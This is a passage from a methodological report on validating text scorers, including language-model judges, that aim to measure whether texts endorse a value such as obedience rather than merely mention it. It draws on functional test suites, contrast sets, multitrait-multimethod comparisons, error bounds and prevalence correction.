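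A scorer might have a large *b*ₛ on plain sentences and a *b*ₛ of zero on negated ones, so the researcher should run the regression separately for each form. The researcher should also account for length, because quotations tend to make a text longer. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) recommends comparing embeddings only among texts of similar length and checking how much of a trend length alone would produce.

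The regression works poorly on unbalanced texts. If nearly every text that mentions obedience supports it, *T* and *S* are nearly identical, and more data of that kind won't separate their effects. Blair and colleagues had the same problem with natural opinions, in which wording and preference tend to correlate.

### What would make a score valid

The crossed set tests one property of a score, and a researcher needs to know which others it leaves untested. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) separates reliability (whether similar inputs give similar scores) from validity (whether the scores mean what people take them to mean). It divides validity into seven aspects, which this report applies to a score for endorsing obedience.

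| Aspect of validity | Question |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? |
| Content | Does the score cover all that endorsement involves, including opposition and whose view a text states? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of endorsement that researchers have already validated? |
| Discriminant | Does it also pick up something else, such as how often a text mentions obedience? |
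| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that didn't go into it, such as the author's answers to a questionnaire? |
| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded expectations, such as a difference between two churches? |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it, for instance to delete documents? |

A presence score can do well on several of these. Its highest-scoring texts are about obedience, so it looks plausible, and it will agree with other presence scores. If most authors who mention obedience favour it, the score may also predict their questionnaire answers. Confusing topic with endorsement is a failure of discriminant validity, so a study can report a lot of validation without testing for it. In *Values in the Wild*, for example, reviewers accepted nearly all of the judge's labels, which is mainly evidence of face validity.

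Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with poorly validated measures can give "a false sense of security". Their example is software that predicts reoffending from arrests. Its scores would probably agree with those of other software that uses arrests, but all of them would miss crimes that lead to no arrest. Similarly, a lexicon and an embedding could agree because both respond to the topic of obedience, even if neither detects whether a text endorses it.

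Reliability doesn't establish validity either. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) discusses language models that infer attitudes from replies to public consultations. Their labels may pick up rhetoric and strategic signalling as well as attitudes, and the error may vary by country or type of organisation. Running the model again would reproduce that error.

### Functional test suites

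Software engineers test programs one function at a time. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied this approach to language processing with CheckList, which uses three types of test. Each type has an obvious version for obedience.

| Type | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | The program labels a simple case correctly | "Children should not have to obey" is opposition |
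| Invariance | An irrelevant change doesn't affect the result | Replace "the minister said" with "the teacher said" |
| Directional expectation | A relevant change moves the result the right way | Add "and he was right" to the minister's claim, which should raise the score |

Invariance and directional tests compare a program's answers before and after a change, so a researcher can run them on thousands of real model answers without labelling them. Swapping the target in stance detection is a directional test.

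Ribeiro and colleagues found serious faults in programs that did well on ordinary test data. RoBERTa was 94.8% accurate at sentiment analysis but failed 30% of the cases in which the writer disagreed with other people, such as "Some people hate you, but I think you are exceptional." Three commercial services failed between 45% and 68% of them. RoBERTa also failed 55% of cases in which the writer asked a question and answered "No". These systems date from 2019, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current models, but a newer scorer could have similar faults despite high accuracy.

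#### Negated hate and counterspeech

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen et al., 2020) is a suite of 29 functional tests for hate speech detectors. The tests draw partly on interviews with 21 people from organisations that work on online hate, several of whom worried that detectors would flag people for quoting abuse to condemn it. Eleven of the tests contain harmless texts that closely resemble hateful ones.

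The table shows accuracy on some of these tests for one of their two BERT models and two commercial tools, Perspective and SiftNinja.

| Texts | Correct label | BERT | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit expressions of hate | Hateful | 88.6% | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Negated hate, such as saying that no member of a group deserves to die | Not hateful | 12.8% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Criticism that quotes hate | Not hateful | 26.6% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
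| Criticism that refers to hate directly | Not hateful | 29.1% | 18.4% | 79.4% |
| All 3,728 cases | – | 63.2% | 76.6% | 33.2% |

Perspective had the best overall accuracy but the worst result on negated hate. BERT's overall accuracy was below the 68.8% it would have scored by calling every case hateful. SiftNinja classified 96.2% of the negated hate correctly, but only because it called hardly anything hateful. Results on harmless texts therefore mean little without results on their hateful counterparts, of which SiftNinja identified only 7.9%.

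A test suite for values could check its labels the way Röttger and colleagues did. Five trained annotators labelled every case, and the researchers dropped any case where fewer than four agreed with the intended label. They also dropped every other case from the same templates, which brought the total removed to 173.

Adapting a test suite to another language can require changing the tests as well as translating the sentences. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten more languages and keeps the counterspeech tests, but it leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. Tests about obedience may have a similar problem if a language's usual word for it already implies approval.

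### Contrast sets

Researchers usually invent the sentences in functional suites. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) started from existing test items instead. Experts made small changes to each item that usually changed its correct label. Under the paper's measure, contrast consistency, a program got credit for an item only if it labelled the original and every changed version correctly.

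One of their ten datasets, PERSPECTRUM, concerns stance. In one item, the text argues that school uniforms emphasise social divisions, so it opposes the claim that pupils should wear uniforms. The same text supports the changed claim, that schools should ban uniforms. RoBERTa labelled 90.3% of the original items correctly and 85.7% of the changed ones, but it got both versions right only 78.8% of the time. The changes hardly affected people, who scored 91.5% before and 90.3% after.

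These fairly good results suggest that the model had learned something about stance. A program that always answered "supports" would have a consistency of zero on pairs with opposite labels, and one that guessed between two labels would average 25%. A researcher could build the same kind of set from real chatbot answers about family life by reversing a recommendation or adding "some parents believe that" in front of a claim.

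For most of the datasets, an expert needed one to three minutes to write each change, so 1,000 changes took 17 to 50 hours. Gardner and colleagues recommend writing them without looking at a particular model's mistakes, because otherwise the set will mostly reflect that model's weaknesses.

Contrast sets and functional suites can prove that a program has a fault, but they can rule out only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

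### Comparing presence and endorsement across methods

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which compares all the correlations between measurements of at least two traits, each measured with at least two methods. A test for this confound can use the presence of obedience in a text and the text's endorsement of obedience as the traits, and a language model judge and a trained classifier as the methods.

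| | Judge: endorsement | Judge: presence | Classifier: endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: presence** | 0.75 | | |
| **Classifier: endorsement** | 0.55 | 0.50 | |
| **Classifier: presence** | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Each method's endorsement score seems to largely repeat its presence score, with a correlation of 0.75 for the judge and 0.78 for the classifier. The two endorsement scores correlate less strongly with each other, at 0.55, though many papers would present that figure as validation. The classifier's presence score also predicts the judge's endorsement score nearly as well as the classifier's endorsement score does (0.52 against 0.55).

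*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's criteria to the personality scores of language models that imitate users. In 99% of 360 tests, different methods of measuring the same trait correlated significantly above zero, but only 68% of the tests also passed the two comparisons with correlations between different traits. Checking only for agreement between methods would have missed nearly all of the failures. Two further datasets gave similar results. The traits that were hardest to tell apart from others included creative imagination and intellectual curiosity, which sound alike. Among values, conformity and security might be similarly hard to tell apart.

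The matrix has two weaknesses here. Presence and endorsement are themselves correlated when most authors favour the values they mention, so a high correlation between their measures proves little unless many of the texts oppose the values they mention. Methods can also agree because they share a component. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* reports a result that held up across several research designs but not across different measures, because every design had used the same instrument.

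### Authors who discuss a value to oppose it

A known-groups test compares authors whose views the researcher already knows. To separate presence from endorsement, the test must include people who write a lot about obedience in order to attack it. Suppose a researcher collects texts by advocates of strict parenting, campaigners against it and cookery writers. A presence score will put both parenting groups above the cookery writers, while a good signed score will put the campaigners below the cookery writers.

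Comparing only the advocates with the cooks would not distinguish the two kinds of score, because the advocates would score higher on both. The test should also include a group like Reddit's atheists, who ranked near the top for relevance to tradition.

*Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009), which used the original Moral Foundations Dictionary to compare sermons, shows how much difference reading the texts can make. Graham and colleagues expected Southern Baptist sermons to express more group loyalty than Unitarian ones, but loyalty words made up 0.52% of the Unitarian sermons and 0.22% of the Baptist ones.

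The researchers then asked raters who didn't know which church each passage came from to read 3,281 uses of the most influential words in context. A use scored +1 if it supported the moral foundation, −1 if it rejected it and 0 if it was unclear or irrelevant. For loyalty, the average was 0.26 in the Unitarian sermons and 0.44 in the Baptist ones, as the researchers had predicted. The Unitarians had often used words such as "individual" to argue against putting the group first.

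In *Which party owns which words?*, Haidt later wrote that raw counts supported most of the study's predictions, and that counting only the uses that truly endorsed a foundation supported all of them. For loyalty, the second claim depends on whether the researcher wants to measure support per use or total support. The ratings are averages per use, and the Unitarians used loyalty words more than twice as often as the Baptists. If the rated words are typical, multiplying frequency by average rating gives about 1.4 net supporting uses per 1,000 words in the Unitarian sermons and 1.0 in the Baptist ones. The Unitarian sermons may therefore have contained more net support for loyalty, even though the Baptists were more favourable each time they used a loyalty word.

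Another drawback is that known groups differ in more than their values. A scorer could separate the two churches by recognising Baptist vocabulary, without measuring what the preachers thought of loyalty. The test is most convincing alongside minimal pairs, which hold vocabulary nearly constant.

### How many test texts are enough

A perfect result on a small sample is weaker than it looks. If a scorer makes no errors in *n* independent cases, the upper limit *u* on its error rate, with 95% confidence, is the solution of

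(1 − *u*)ⁿ = 0.05

since a scorer with an error rate of *u* would have only a 5% chance of such a clean run. For 80 cases, *u* is 3.7%. Dividing 3 by *n* gives almost the same answer, 3.75%, and is easier to do in one's head.

| Cases, with no errors | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

If only 8 of the 80 texts discuss obedience without endorsing it, and the scorer makes no errors on them, the 95% upper limit on its error rate for that kind of text is 31%. The scorer could wrongly count almost a third of such texts as support and still pass. When there are errors, the uncertainty is larger than people tend to expect. Eight errors in 80 texts is a rate of 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 19%.

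Random sampling is an inefficient way to find the texts that matter. In the example at the start of this section, 4% of the texts opposed obedience, so a researcher would have to label about 1,475 texts to find 59 opposing ones. Writing the texts, or searching for likely examples and labelling those, takes much less work. The full crossed set would need 1,416 texts for 59 in each of its 24 cells, but a researcher could start with the cells where the measure is most likely to fail.

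The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, but texts from one template are not. Röttger and colleagues first generated 3,901 cases, of which 3,495 came from 460 templates. A program that misreads a template will probably misread most of the cases made from it, so 59 sentences from one template are closer to a single test than to 59 independent ones.

### Correcting the share of endorsing texts

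Knowing a scorer's error rates can also help to repair its counts. Let θ be the true share of documents that endorse obedience, *q* the share of endorsing documents that the scorer flags, and *f* the share of all other documents that it wrongly flags. The total share flagged is then *p* = *q*θ + *f*(1 − θ), and solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* − *f*) / (*q* − *f*)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets it out for language models used as judges. The researcher estimates *q* and *f* by comparing the scorer's labels with human labels on a sample.

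The two corpora from the previous section each contain 5% endorsing documents. The scorer flagged 14.3% of corpus A and 7.2% of corpus B, and it caught 90% of the endorsing documents in both. In A, it also wrongly flagged 10.3% of the non-endorsing documents. Correcting A's flagged rate for these errors gives (0.143 − 0.103)/(0.900 − 0.103), or 5%, which matches the true share.

If the researcher saves money by using A's error rates for B as well, the correction gives (0.072 − 0.103)/(0.900 − 0.103), or about −4%, which is impossible. Using B's error rates for A gives 13%, which is wrong but plausible enough to go unnoticed.

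The failure comes from confusing discussion with endorsement. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes it as an advantage of this kind of correction that it still works when the share of positive cases changes. But that requires *q* and *f* to stay the same, and *f* covers both documents that only discuss obedience and irrelevant ones. The scorer flags the first kind far more often. Corpus A contains five times as much discussion as B, so its *f* is higher even though the scorer treats each kind of document identically in both.

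Adding labels from the wrong corpus won't validate a measurement on the right one. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) uses the term "transport assumption" for the assumption that results from one dataset hold on another, and points out that a larger calibration sample narrows the uncertainty interval without removing that assumption.

#### Labelling a sample from each corpus

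The safest remedy is to label a random sample of the corpus in question. The scorer still saves work, because it shows where to look. Suppose people label 200 flagged documents from A and 200 unflagged ones, and find that 63 of the flagged documents and one of the unflagged documents endorse obedience. The estimate is

0.143 × 63/200 + 0.857 × 1/200 = 4.9%

with a margin of roughly 1.2 percentage points either way. Labelling 400 documents at random without using the scorer would give a margin of about 2.1 points. The researcher would then repeat the procedure for corpus B.

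Within each group, the sample has to be random, because a convenient set of clear examples would understate the errors. If some documents count for more than others, for example because more people read them, the labelled sample should reflect that. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends drawing the labelled sample with the same probabilities and weights as the main sample, since the scorer may do worse on the documents that count most.

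The human labels need checking as well. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that if annotators make mistakes, the estimated error rates measure how often the scorer disagrees with them rather than how often it is wrong. Annotators often disagree about whether a text expresses a value at all, so their mistakes could matter as much as the scorer's.

Even modest measurement errors may reverse a small difference between models. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* examined three differences between pairs of systems: +2.3, +7.0 and −16.7 percentage points. If each system's rate could be off by five points, only the 16.7-point difference was certain to keep its direction. A claim that one model supports obedience 7 percentage points more often than another needs error rates well below 7%.

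### The weakness of written test texts

Purpose-written test sentences can reveal a specific fault well, but they are a poor guide to how often it occurs. The cases in HateCheck average about nine words, while a chatbot's answer may run to several hundred, with a quotation in one paragraph and a recommendation in another. A scorer that handles each correctly on its own could still combine them wrongly.

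Perspective flagged over 80% of the counterspeech in HateCheck, but only 20% of the real replies to hate speech that Gligorić and colleagues collected. The studies used different versions of the tool and different scores, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, HateCheck's counterspeech puts explicit hate and its rejection in one short sentence, which may be unusually hard for a program that relies on keywords.

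Written tests can also be too easy. Röttger and colleagues left out humour because people disagreed about which jokes were hateful, and any suite that requires near-unanimous labels will exclude its most ambiguous cases. A perfect score on the remaining cases is no evidence about irony or about a parent who defends obedience only under certain conditions. If a language model writes the sentences, they may share phrasing that makes the stance easier for a similar model to detect. Once researchers publish a suite, its sentences may also end up in later models' training data.

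These problems are a reason to use texts written for the test and real texts for different purposes. The crossed set can show that a scorer ignores negation. A random sample of the texts under study can show how often this causes errors in practice, and small edits to those texts can confirm the cause.

### A reporting checklist

A study that claims to measure endorsement should report:

- the definition of each value, the exact target, and whether the score can go below zero
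- whose views count, and what happens to quotations and to text written at a user's request
- recall for support, neutrality and opposition separately
- the number of test texts and errors in each cell, with an upper limit wherever there were no errors
- the share of minimal pairs in which the scorer got both texts right
- the topic and stance coefficients
- how often annotators agreed on presence, and how often they agreed on stance when they both saw the value
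- where the labelled texts came from, and whether each model or corpus had its own sample
- a random selection of high-scoring texts for readers to judge for themselves
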